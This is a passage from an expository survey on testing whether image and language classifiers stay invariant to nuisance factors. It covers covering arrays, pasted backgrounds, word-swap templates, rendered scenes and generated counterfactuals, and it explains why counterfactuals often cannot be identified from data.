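In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used covering arrays to test image classifiers. Their method, PromptAttack, describes each combination in words and uses a text-to-image model to generate images of it. For minivans, they varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. A three-way array reduced these to 1,230. They generated 16 images for each and ranked the combinations by the median probability that a classifier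 gave to a particular wrong answer. Using the median prevents one or two badly generated images from deciding the result.

A small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, was one of the combinations most often mistaken for a snowplough. The classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowploughs, but it consistently recognised the minivan when only one of the factors changed. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are orange and in snowy forests more often than minivans are, and that a rear view hides whether there is a plough on the front. At least three factors together were needed to explain most of the variation in the snowplough scores.

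This result supports three-way testing over changing one factor at a time, and finding the error took only 6.6% of the combinations. But the search did not cover the other 17,490, so it cannot show how many errors the array missed.

The images also do not form counterfactual pairs, because the generator draws a new minivan each time. The test measures error rates for groups of images, and these can differ for reasons other than the named factors. The generator also does not always follow the description. In a separate check with 100 kinds of car picture, another model recognised the requested combination in about 89% of images. An array whose descriptions cover every triple may therefore produce images that miss some of them.

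Bad drawings are probably not the main cause of the snowplough errors. The classifier VGG16 mislabelled 25% of the images of the orange minivan as snowploughs, while ConvNeXt-B mislabelled only 1% of the same images. If the images had shown snowploughs, both should have made this error often. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that fitted the description, and the classifiers labelled between six and eight of them as snowploughs, so the weakness seems real. The error rates from the drawn images are less reliable, since ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on six of the 16 real photographs, though that sample is very small and hand-picked.

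### Ordering and searching

Some versions are more worth testing than others. A classifier that misses a cow in a car park has a more serious fault than one that misses a cow in a bathtub, because cows are sometimes found in car parks. In *Background Invariance Testing According to Semantic Proximity*, Liao and Chen choose backgrounds by how closely their contents relate to the original scene.

Their method first uses software to label what is in the photograph, such as sky and trees. Many photographs yield fewer than three labels, so the method adds related ones from a network of labels. The strength of the link from "tree" to "water", for example, is the share of pictures with trees that also contain water. From "sky" and "tree", the method reaches labels such as "field road", "vegetable garden" and "water", and further steps lead to more distantly related ones. It then picks 32 backgrounds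 with these labels from a collection of 20,000 scenes and pastes the object onto each.

Liao and Chen plotted the results for 250 classifiers by how far each background was from the original scene. Three machine-learning practitioners used the plots to judge each classifier as invariant, borderline or not invariant. The table compares ways of choosing the backgrounds. Neuron coverage, a measure of variety, is the share of the network's units that the test images activate. Agreement measures how consistently the three practitioners judged the classifiers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

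| Choice of backgrounds | Neuron coverage | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.681 | 0.384 |
| Nearest to the original | 0.133 | 0.906 |
| Spread across distances | 0.667 | 0.531 |
| Labels chosen with CLIP | 0.591 | 0.640 |
| Labels chosen with the network | 0.652 | 0.649 |

The network of labels kept nearly all the variety of random selection and made the judgements much more consistent. The plots also showed differences between classifiers that ordinary scores did not. Four classifiers had the same accuracy and worst-case accuracy, yet the practitioners passed one, failed two and called the fourth borderline.

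However, people can agree and still be wrong, and a test that activates many units may still miss the failures that matter in use. Choosing backgrounds this way also gives up the guarantee that comes with random sampling, so we cannot use Hoeffding's formula to extend the flip rate on 32 selected backgrounds to the other 19,968.

A tester who wants to find failures can use each result to choose the next version. If sand lowers the score for "cow", for example, the next tests can keep the sand and vary the light. This can find a rare failure far sooner than random draws. Testers can use this method to check whether any version changes the decision, and random sampling to estimate how many do.

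The share of decisions that change can be much smaller than the share of images with at least one background that changes the decision. Suppose each of 1,000 backgrounds has an independent 0.3% chance of changing the decision on a given image. Then 0.3% of decisions change, but 95% of images have at least one background that changes the decision, and 95% is the figure a thorough search would give. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues fooled a classifier on 87.5% of images by choosing the most damaging background for each one, which does not mean that 87.5% of backgrounds were damaging.

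The worst case is the right target if an attacker can choose the input or a single failure would be unacceptable. For most other purposes, the tester also needs to know how common failures are. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of invariance unless it covered every version or the score has a known structure, such as the additive one, that lets the tester calculate the worst case.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) combines searching with probability estimates. Its algorithm prioritizes the continuations of a text that are most likely to be harmful, and uses what it finds to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful output. Language models suit this method because they assign a probability to every continuation they might produce. Backgrounds in photographs have no such probabilities, so a tester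 who finds a damaging background still has to work out how often it occurs.

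## The case for changes made by rule: pasted backgrounds, word swaps and rendered scenes

A tester can use sampling or covering arrays to choose which versions to test, but someone still has to make those versions. The simplest way is to write a rule, such as "cut out the cow and paste it onto this picture of sand" or "replace every 'he' with 'she'", and have a computer apply it to every case.

Changes made by rule cost little, and the tester knows exactly what each rule does. A rule gives the same result every time, so two laboratories can test their models on identical pairs. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* records the seed behind every random draw, so anyone can rebuild its pictures. A rule also tends to fail in the same way each time, so a tester who finds a fault in a small sample can correct the rule and rerun it on everything. A learned image model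 can fail differently on every picture, so it needs more of the human checks that make up most of the cost of a large test.

Rules also avoid the risk that a learned model will put back the object an edit was meant to remove. To hide an object in a photograph, Xiao and colleagues covered it with copies of a strip of the photograph's background. They chose this crude method because a model trained to fill holes might have learned to add an insect to a picture of a flower, even when an insect was the object being hidden.

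### Crops, colours, blur and noise

The simplest rules change a whole image. A crop keeps a randomly placed rectangle and enlarges it. Colour jitter multiplies the brightness, contrast or saturation by a random amount. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and noise adds a small random number to each pixel. In each case the tester defines a set of transformations, such as every brightness factor from 0.6 to 1.4, and draws from it at random.

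Developers use the same transformations in training, where the practice is called data augmentation. They show the model transformed images with the correct labels and adjust it to reduce its average error on them. This does not directly require the model to give the same output for every version of an image, so someone still has to test for invariance. In that test, the model stays fixed, and the tester measures the flip rate between images and their transformed versions. The test does not need labels, because it compares the model's answers on the original and transformed images.

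The tester also has to use only transformations that are valid for the images being tested. A mirrored photo of a cow still shows a cow, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the wrong side, and a tight crop can remove the object altogether.

Testing a model on the same kinds and ranges of changes it was trained on can make it look more robust than it is. If the model trained on brightness factors from 0.6 to 1.4, a low flip rate over that range shows that the training worked, but gives little reason to expect a low rate at a factor of 0.2, or under a street lamp that leaves half the cow in shadow. Xiao and colleagues trained all their own models with random crops, mirror images and colour jitter, and these models still depended heavily on backgrounds.

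### Pasted backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues measured that dependence with seven edited variants of the ImageNet-9 photographs. They used GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and removed badly cut objects from the test set by hand. The table shows how a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, performed on each variant after training on unedited photographs from IN-9L, a larger set with the same nine classes. Random guessing would score about 11%.

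| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object's outline filled with black | 55.8% |
| Rectangle around the object covered with background | 43.6% |
| Rectangle around the object filled with black | 34.0% |

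Accuracy fell by 20.7 points between the unedited photographs and the random backgrounds, but not all of that fall comes from the change of background class. Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could also confuse a classifier. As a control, another variant pastes a dog from one photograph onto the background of another dog photograph, so the picture has the same pasting faults but the background still suggests "dog". Xiao and colleagues therefore defined the *background gap* as the accuracy on same-class backgrounds minus the accuracy on random ones, which is 14.3 points here.

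The control can change the conclusion. Another ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet, scored 96.2% on the unedited photographs, 82.3% on same-class backgrounds and 76.3% on random backgrounds. Its background gap, the difference between the last two scores, is 6.0 points, less than half that of the first model. Most of its 19.9-point fall from unedited photographs to random backgrounds came from pasting in a different background at all, even one from the same class. Without the control, the two models would look about equally dependent on backgrounds.

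Across all the architectures tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. ImageNet has more images and finer classes, but in separate experiments neither reduced the gap by much. More accurate models generally had smaller gaps, even though they were better at guessing the class from the background alone.

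Xiao and colleagues searched for worst-case backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the model predict the background's class instead of the object's. Some backgrounds caused this error repeatedly. One, from an insect photograph, made the model predict "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, though most insect backgrounds caused the error far less often.

Even with simple rules, these images contained an unintended clue. A model trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, twice the rate of guessing. It probably used the size of the blank rectangle, which reveals the size of the missing object. This is a flaw in the edit, but because the rule was open, researchers could work out the likely cause and measure the effect.

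### Training on pasted backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also trained models on the edited images, and their results show the problem with testing a model on the same kind of images it was trained on. Each row below gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on one kind of image. The columns show its accuracy on new images of the same kind, on objects with random backgrounds and on unedited photographs.

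| Training images | Same kind | Random backgrounds | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.0% | 53.6% | 86.0% |
| Object on black | 84.2% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Next-class backgrounds | 78.1% | 53.3% | 52.3% |
| Random backgrounds | 71.5% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The model trained on black backgrounds never saw any others, so it could not learn a background shortcut or learn to ignore backgrounds. It scored 84.2% on more objects against black, but 35.9% on random backgrounds, far worse than the model trained on ordinary photographs. A tester who saw only the first score might call the model robust to the removal of backgrounds and miss its failure on random ones.

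In the next-class images, every dog appears on a background from a bird photograph, and the other classes follow a similar pattern. A model can do well on these images by learning that a bird's background means "dog". That may be why the model trained on them scored 78.1% on images of the same kind but only 52.3% on ordinary photographs.

Training on random backgrounds nearly closed the gap between the model's accuracy on same-class and random backgrounds. However, its accuracy on unedited photographs was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the model trained on them. Some of this drop is expected, because the model no longer uses a helpful clue. Some may come from training only on pasted pictures and testing on natural ones. More data also helped. The model in the first table, which had about four times as many ordinary photographs, scored 75.6% on random backgrounds and 96.3% on unedited photographs,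 although it kept a large gap.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is avoidable, at least in some settings. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) retrained YOLO, a model that finds and labels objects, on its usual photographs plus about 11,000 edited ones, roughly 9% extra. The edits included new backgrounds and rotated or resized objects. On unedited photographs, the retrained models missed 9% to 21% fewer objects than the original, and a standard measure of accuracy rose by 1.1% to 2.6%. The models also produced 22% to 36% more detections in total, which accounts for some of the fall in misses. Xiao and colleagues replaced the ordinary photographs with edited ones instead of adding to them, which probably explains much of the difference.

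*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses synthetic images to train vision-language encoders to ignore backgrounds. These encoders turn pictures into features that can be matched with text, and the paper finds that the object and the background contribute to these features nearly additively. If this holds widely, a modest number of pasted backgrounds could reveal a lot about the combinations that weren't tested, as with additive models in general.

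### How newer models handle changed backgrounds

Models still show background gaps. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language encoders on about 92 million image-caption pairs, varying only the training objective, and tested them on ImageNet-9.

| Training objective | Unedited | Same-class background | Random background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE (as in CLIP) | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
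| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their own method, LeVLJEPA, is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because its accuracy falls least when the photographs are edited. SigLIP does slightly better on the background gap. The differences are small on both measures, and all three models have background gaps close to those of the classifiers from 2020.

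*A Hard Background Pairing* replaces random backgrounds with a fixed assignment. It gives each of its eight kinds of object a different kind of background, and searches the 40,320 possible assignments for the hardest. It used twenty classifiers to select the assignment, then tested a separate group on new photographs. The second group's average accuracy was 50.3% over random assignments and 43.7% on the hardest one. Accuracy fell most for aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. For aeroplanes, it was about 23 points lower than on their random backgrounds. Weaker classifiers generally lost more accuracy.

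As a more direct control for pasting, the paper also pastes each object back onto its own background and excludes any classifier whose number of correct answers then changes by more than 8 in 800. Six of the 20 classifiers in the second group failed this check on the new photographs. Pasting an object back onto its own background should make no difference, so this many failures shows why a raw fall in accuracy on pasted images is hard to interpret. In this case, however, the fall was about the same with all 20 classifiers included.

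Object detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them, mostly fail by missing objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved single objects onto scenes with nothing else to detect, the five detectors they tested missed 90% to 227% more objects. False detections fell by 33% to 61%, perhaps partly because the new scenes were empty. They found a similar but weaker pattern when they sorted unedited photographs by how often each object occurs in that kind of scene.

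Context also strongly affects models that answer questions about images. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked models to count things in altered versions of familiar images, such as the stripes on an Adidas-like logo with an extra stripe. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points.

*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) changed the questions instead of the images. OpenAI's GPT-5 got a perfect score on 50 questions about whether an object was present, such as a bat on a baseball field. When the questions were about present objects that did not fit the scene, or absent objects that did, its score fell to about 61 out of 100. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to context because the images were identical. However, the new questions were about different objects, which may be smaller or harder to see, so these are not counterfactual pairs. Asking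 about the same object after editing only its surroundings would separate the two explanations.

*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to writing inside an image. It added a sentence to a photograph denying that a visible object was there and, as a control, a sentence confirming that it was. Both versions contain added text, so the difference in errors reflects what the text means. Models misled by the false sentence remained confident, averaging 0.86 compared with 0.94 on clean images. Among 18 models, those that relied most on written text were not the ones that relied most on the scene. The correlation was, if anything, negative, though the sample was too small to be sure. A good result for one nuisance factor is therefore weak evidence about another.

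These tests used small models or models from 2025 and earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### Word swaps and templates

Rules take even less work to apply to text. A tester can replace a name and its pronouns in a real document, or write a template and fill in the blank, such as "[Name] earns £48,000 and wants to borrow £200,000. Should the bank approve the loan?" A script can combine 20 templates with 50 names into 1,000 prompts in a fraction of a second. Prompts from the same template are identical except for the name.

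The triage audit by Young and Matthews applied this method to decisions with real consequences. A random sample of real men and women would isolate the effect less well, because their symptoms would differ too. But each swap changed both the gender and the first name, so we cannot tell which one a model responded to. Swapping one woman's name for another's would help, because a model that changes its answer as often between Emma and Laura as between Emma and Liam is probably not responding to gender.

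Simple gender swaps often break the grammar, and a model may then react to the garbled sentence rather than to the change in gender. "His" becomes "her" in "his notes" but "hers" in "the notes are his". "Her" becomes "his" in "her notes" but "him" in "the nurse saw her", so the rule has to identify the word's role in the sentence. Replacing "he" with a singular "they" means changing the verb too, and in French or Spanish many adjectives must also change. The rule may also miss a reference, leaving a man described as "Mrs" two paragraphs later. Or it may change a word it should have left alone, such as the "will" in "the patient will return" when the patient is called Will.

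A word swap can be grammatical and still change the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "that's so gay" removes the insult, so a toxicity classifier should treat the two versions differently. Swapping the name of a famous person can make a true statement false. A name can also suggest someone's age, social class and religion as well as their gender or ethnicity, so a tester who replaces "Emily" with "Lakisha" to study race may be changing the apparent class too.

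Using many names from each group reduces the influence of any one name's peculiarities, but it does not separate ethnicity from class if the two are correlated across the whole list. Testers can also compare the effect of a name swap with that of a harmless paraphrase. All of this is easier to control in templates than in real documents, but templates are shorter and more uniform than the text a model processes in use. A model's output might change with the name in a ten-page file even if it doesn't in a one-line loan application.

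### Staged and rendered scenes

Pasting an object onto a new background does not change the light on it or show its other side. A tester can vary both realistically by photographing real objects in arranged positions. ObjectNet, published by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues in 2019, is the best-known collection of such photographs. People photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the background, rotation and camera angle. Xiao and colleagues describe the photographs as showing objects in unfamiliar orientations against unconventional backgrounds, and note that models trained on ordinary photographs were much less accurate on them.

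Performance has since improved. *DINOv3* (2025) reports ObjectNet accuracies for several models of similar size that were not trained on ObjectNet's categories. The original CLIP scored 72.3%, a version of DINOv3 80.5% and SigLIP 2 84.4%. Staged photographs have no pasted edges or artificial shadows, so these scores are more believable than those on composites. But a single accuracy figure combines the effects of background, rotation and angle, so it can't be used to identify which of them caused an error. People also can't return an object to exactly the same position after moving it, so precise pairs are hard to collect.

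Computer graphics solve that problem. The tester places a digital model of an object in a digital scene and sets each property with a number. To change one property between two images, the tester only has to change one number. The object never existed outside the computer, so none of its versions is more real than the others, and the tester can fill every cell in its row of the table.

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a general tool for testing models on rendered scenes. The user supplies the objects and backgrounds and chooses what to vary, such as pose, distance, lighting or surface texture. The software renders the scenes, runs the model on them and records the results. A complex scene took about 15 seconds to render, but by spreading the work over many processors, the tool reached about 100 images a second. At that rate, all the versions in the ten-factor example would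 take about 27 hours.

They mainly tested a ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They placed a coffee mug in 408 environments and found that it was easiest to recognise outdoors, against skies, fields and mountains, and hardest indoors and in cities. We would expect the opposite if the classifier simply used a mug's usual setting as a clue. The outdoor scenes were plainer, and accuracy was generally lower on backgrounds with more visible edges, so clutter is a likely explanation. A pasted-background test with only two or three scenes could easily have missed this pattern.

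Controlling each factor separately also reveals interactions between factors. The classifier usually recognised an orange enlarged to twice its normal size, but failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene. Leclerc and colleagues also noticed that accuracy fell when the inside of a mug was visible, and suspected that the classifier relied on seeing coffee there. They filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. From a fixed viewpoint, the classifier gave the same label for every mixture only 20.7% of the time, and the label was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. One of the researchers went from the suspicion to this result in less than a day.

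To check whether such findings apply to real objects, they modelled a real room and chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated each scene in the room, lining up the object with a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera's view. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. If its results on the two had been unrelated, the expected agreement would have been 50%, because it had failed on half of the chosen renderings.

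This is good evidence that the renderings captured real weaknesses, but it comes from only one room, so it does not directly confirm the findings about the 408 backgrounds. Agreement also tended to be lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used rendered scenes to check whether controlled changes reveal a shortcut known to be available. The classifiers had to name an object's shape, but during training the colour of the wall usually gave the answer away. The paper compared each classifier's response to a new wall colour with its response to a new shape, while gradually revealing both images in a pair. Across 52 stages of training, this comparison had a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy the classifier lost when the colours pointed to the wrong shapes. The scenes are far simpler than photographs, but they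 allowed the measurement to be compared with a known cause.

The main limit on rendering is the supply of digital objects. Leclerc and colleagues had 3D models for 16 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, usually one or two per class, so a result about "mugs" is a result about one mug. Even in an easy pose on a plain white background, the classifier recognised that mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for photographs of mugs in ImageNet. For the rendered bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84%. The rendered mug and bowl therefore differed from real ones in some way even before the background was changed.

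Later datasets are larger. In 2023, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues released PUG, a set of images made with Unreal Engine, which is used to make many video games. Its animal collection combines 70 animals with 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, giving 215,040 images. Each animal appears in all 3,072 combinations, so a tester can calculate the flip rate and the worst case over them without sampling error.

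But a real cow may have mud on its legs, stand behind a fence or cast a shadow on uneven ground, and someone has to build each of these details before a renderer can vary them. A classifier that passes on all 3,072 versions of a digital cow shows only that it can handle those backgrounds, sizes, textures and angles for that cow. Testers usually have no digital model of an X-ray or a customer's complaint, so they have to alter the real input.

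## The case for counterfactuals made by generative models

A generative model can change a real image or text in ways that nobody could write down as a rule. For example, a person's chest changes in many small ways between the ages of 52 and 82, and no list of pixel operations could add them all to an X-ray. A model trained on thousands of X-rays can learn how age usually shows and apply those changes to one patient's image, producing a *generated counterfactual*. The tester doesn't need a digital replica of the patient, a similar second patient or a second scan.

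Generative models can also fix errors that rule-based edits leave behind. When an editing model moves a cow from a pasture to a beach, it can repaint the shadows and the light on the cow, which would be wrong if the background were simply pasted in. It can do this even for combinations that rarely occur in collected data. For many real inputs, using a generative model is probably the only way to get more than one version of the same input.

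### Editing a photograph through its caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) uses language to control the edit. Given a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, with the correct label "dog sled", a captioning model first describes the picture in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one element of the caption (the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the type of image), for example by replacing the huskies with schnauzers. A filter discards any edit too close in meaning to the correct label, because such an edit could change the right answer.

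A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match the new caption. Diffusion models turn random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by text. To edit a real photograph, LANCE runs this process backwards to find noise that would regenerate it, then forwards with the new caption, reusing some of the model's internal maps of which parts of the original picture belong together. This keeps most of the scene in place, whereas PromptAttack generates a new minivan every time. A last filter discards images whose edits do not match the change in the caption.

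Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognise by their surroundings. The table shows the share of images each classifier labelled correctly.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Regenerated with the original caption | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
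| One random word changed | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
| One chosen element changed | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The second row is a control in which the diffusion model regenerated each photograph without an edit. This barely reduced accuracy, so regeneration alone does not explain the falls in the last row. But repainting a background is harder than regenerating a picture unchanged, and the control does not measure how much damage a larger edit does. Repeating the test with a different image editor would help separate that damage from the effect of the new background.

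Some of the edits also changed the correct label. Fifteen people rated 50 of the images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. In one failure, the editor turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". If 5% of the images no longer showed the labelled object, that alone could account for about four points of the 5.8-point fall in ResNet-50's accuracy. Background edits are a particular worry. They changed the classifiers' confidence the most, but people also rated them the least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region.

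Other edits changed more than one attribute at once. When "woman" became "lifeguard" in the caption, the diffusion model also changed the person's apparent gender and added muscle. When "people" became "athletes", it also changed their apparent race.

Image editors have improved since 2023, but captions are still imprecise instructions. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) points out that editing by text alone works badly for continuous quantities, such as the volume of the fluid-filled cavities in a brain scan, and often changes unrelated attributes. Its method leaves a text-to-image model unchanged and trains an additional network that supplies the attributes as numbers. A causal graph records which attributes affect others, and this determines what else should change when one is edited.

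### Regenerating an X-ray from a causal model

A *structural causal model* computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything else about the case. For a chest X-ray, the equation might be

image = f(age, sex, race, disease, u),

where u covers the shape of this patient's ribs, the angle of the shoulders and whatever else the listed attributes leave out. Neural networks can learn f from X-rays with recorded attributes.

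Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, show the X-ray of a 52-year-old white man with pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. To see how it would look if he were 82, the method takes three steps:

1. **Abduction.** An encoder network takes the X-ray and the man's recorded attributes and infers u.
2. **Action.** The tester sets his age to 82.
3. **Prediction.** A decoder network generates an X-ray from the new age and the same u.

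De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, also carry over fine detail that the encoder misses. For each pixel, the decoder gives an expected brightness μ and a spread σ. The method records how unusual the real pixel x is,

ε = (x − μ) / σ,

and makes the new pixel equally unusual for the new age. Suppose the real brightness is 0.70, and at age 52 the decoder expects 0.60 with a spread of 0.05. Then ε is 2. If the decoder expects 0.50 with a spread of 0.06 at age 82, the new pixel is 0.50 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.62.

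The action step can change more than the tester wants. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models* (2024) introduced the generator that Ibrahim and colleagues use, and in its causal graph for chest X-rays, age affects disease. If making a healthy man older also gave him an effusion, a changed diagnosis would be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues' formula therefore varies only age and sex and keeps the other listed attributes fixed, so a man with an effusion still has it when his age is changed to 82. Lung size is also fixed, so the female version of this man has lungs as large as his, although women's lungs are smaller on average. The test therefore measures the effect of sex apart from lung size.

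Counterfactual Generative Networks (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) were an early attempt to give a generator separate controls for an object's shape, texture and background. They produced each one separately and then combined them, so a user could put one animal's texture on another's shape. But a counterfactual pair for a real photograph has to start from that photograph, and these networks only composed new images.

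### Different counterfactuals from the same data

A regenerated X-ray can look convincing and still be wrong, because ordinary data rarely determine the correct counterfactual. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives a small example, retold here with two scanners. Each patient has a hidden number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Scanner B records a brightness of U, while scanner A records U − 1 according to one causal model and −U according to another.

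Under both models, scanner A's readings spread evenly between −1 and 0. If each patient has only one scan, no amount of data can tell the models apart. Yet they disagree about what scanner B would have recorded for a patient whom scanner A has already scanned:

| Reading on scanner A | Scanner B, first model | Scanner B, second model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

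The difference can reverse the result of an invariance test. Suppose a classifier reports disease when scanner A reads above −0.5 or scanner B reads above 0.5. The flip rate, the share of patients whose diagnosis changes between scanners, is zero if the first model is true and 100% if the second is. Scanning a few patients on both machines would show which model is true, but such paired measurements are impossible for a factor like sex.

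Even experimental data may not be enough to determine counterfactuals. In an example from *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022), a drug appears to have no effect on a disease in both observational and experimental data. Two causal models can fit all of those data and disagree about what would have happened to individual patients.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proved that images and their labels almost never determine an image counterfactual, and that knowing the causal graph does not solve the problem. In their example, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Suppose an editor makes a young man without grey hair look older. The data are consistent with any probability from 25% to 50% that his hair turns grey. Of 100 young men, 20 have grey hair, and 40 should have it at the older age. If the first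 20 stay grey, 20 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 25%. If all of the first 20 lose their grey hair, which the data do not rule out, 40 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 50%. Pan and Bareinboim describe two models with the same data and the same causal graph, one of which gives 40% and the other 25%.

They also describe two models of how ageing affects smiling. In one, ageing has no effect, and in the other it always reverses whether a person smiles. Half the people smile at every age, so the photographs have the same statistics under both models. Their proposed remedy is to name the features that matter and require the generator's probabilities for those features to stay within the range that the data allow. This standard is sensible, but it covers only labelled features, and a classifier may well respond to an unlabelled one.

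A generator will still produce counterfactuals when its training data fit more than one causal model. *Position* (2025) reports an experiment in which the same method was trained on data from two causal models that produce the same distribution. Its typical error on the counterfactuals was 0.158 for the first model and 0.583 for the second, apparently because it learned the first model's structure both times.

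Additional assumptions can narrow the choice to a single answer. If a higher U always gives a higher reading on both scanners, only the first model remains possible. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman proved a result of this kind for outcomes that are single numbers. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) extends it to images. The paper assumes that no hidden cause affects both the image and its attributes, and that the mapping from noise to image preserves a version of rank order that works in many dimensions. The order assumption is plausible for two scanners that both show dense tissue as bright. It is harder to defend for age or sex, and ordinary data cannot confirm it.

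### Three checks on a generator

Without true counterfactuals to compare against, developers check whether a generator has the properties that any causal model must have. *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) shows how to measure three of these properties. Let G(x, a, b) be the image that the generator makes from x when a factor changes from a to b.

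| Property | Test | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Request the value the image already has: G(x, a, a) | The original image |
| Effectiveness | Request b, then have a classifier read the factor from G(x, a, b) | The classifier reads b |
| Reversibility | Change to b and back: G(G(x, a, b), b, a) | The original image |

Reversibility is a fair requirement only when each image and its attributes determine a single value of the noise, which developers often cannot establish.

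A useless generator can pass some of these checks. Monteiro and colleagues compared several generators on coloured handwritten digits, including one that returned every image unchanged. It scored perfectly on composition and reversibility, but when a new digit was requested, the classifier detected it only 10.5% of the time, about the rate of chance. Another generator, which ignored the original image and drew a new one, produced the requested digit 97% of the time but did badly on the other two checks. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that the scores show which of two generators is better only if one scores higher on all three checks.

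Repeating a check can reveal damage that is hard to see after a single edit. One of the better generators produced the requested digit 98.7% of the time. When it was asked to leave an image unchanged, its composition error was 6.0 after one request and 17.4 after ten. The generator that ignored the original had an error of 19.0 after one request, which suggests that the better generator had kept little of the original image by the tenth.

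A model can pass all three checks perfectly and still produce false counterfactuals. In the scanner example, one model converts a reading y from scanner A into y + 1 and the other converts it into −y. Both leave a reading unchanged when the scanner stays the same, produce valid readings for scanner B, and recover y exactly when the change is reversed. Yet one implies a flip rate of zero and the other 100%. The three properties hold in every causal model, so checking them cannot identify the model that produced the data.

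The effectiveness check also depends on a second classifier, which may use shortcuts too. In one version of the digit data, each digit usually had its own range of colours. Classifiers trained on these data read the digit correctly 90.7% of the time, compared with 99.2% for classifiers trained on randomly coloured digits. Resampling the training data to break the link between digit and colour raised the lower figure to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators barely changed, so an imperfect classifier can still be good enough to compare them.

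Correlated data did more harm to the generators themselves. In one generator, requesting a new digit changed the colour by about 1.3% of the colour scale when colours were random, but by 10.7% when each digit had its own colours. Giving 1% of the images random colours and resampling the data reduced this error to 2.3%. This matters because testers are most interested in factors that are correlated with the label. A generator trained only on images of cows on grass may change the cow when it changes the grass, and adding even a few real images of cows on sand could help a great deal.

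### Editing from the most likely explanation

The same input can arise in more than one way, and an editor that considers only the most likely way will miss some of its counterfactuals. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with Veitch and colleagues' example of a classifier that predicts how helpful a review is and should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine reviewers in ten are straightforward, and the rest are sarcastic:

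| Reviewer | Tone if they liked the product | Tone if they disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive | Negative |
| Sarcastic | Neutral | Positive |

Reviewers like half of the products, so a positive review has a 90% chance of coming from a straightforward reviewer who liked the product and a 10% chance of coming from a sarcastic one who did not. An editor that treats the review as straightforward rewrites it in a negative tone, and never produces the neutral review that the sarcastic reviewer would have written after liking the product.

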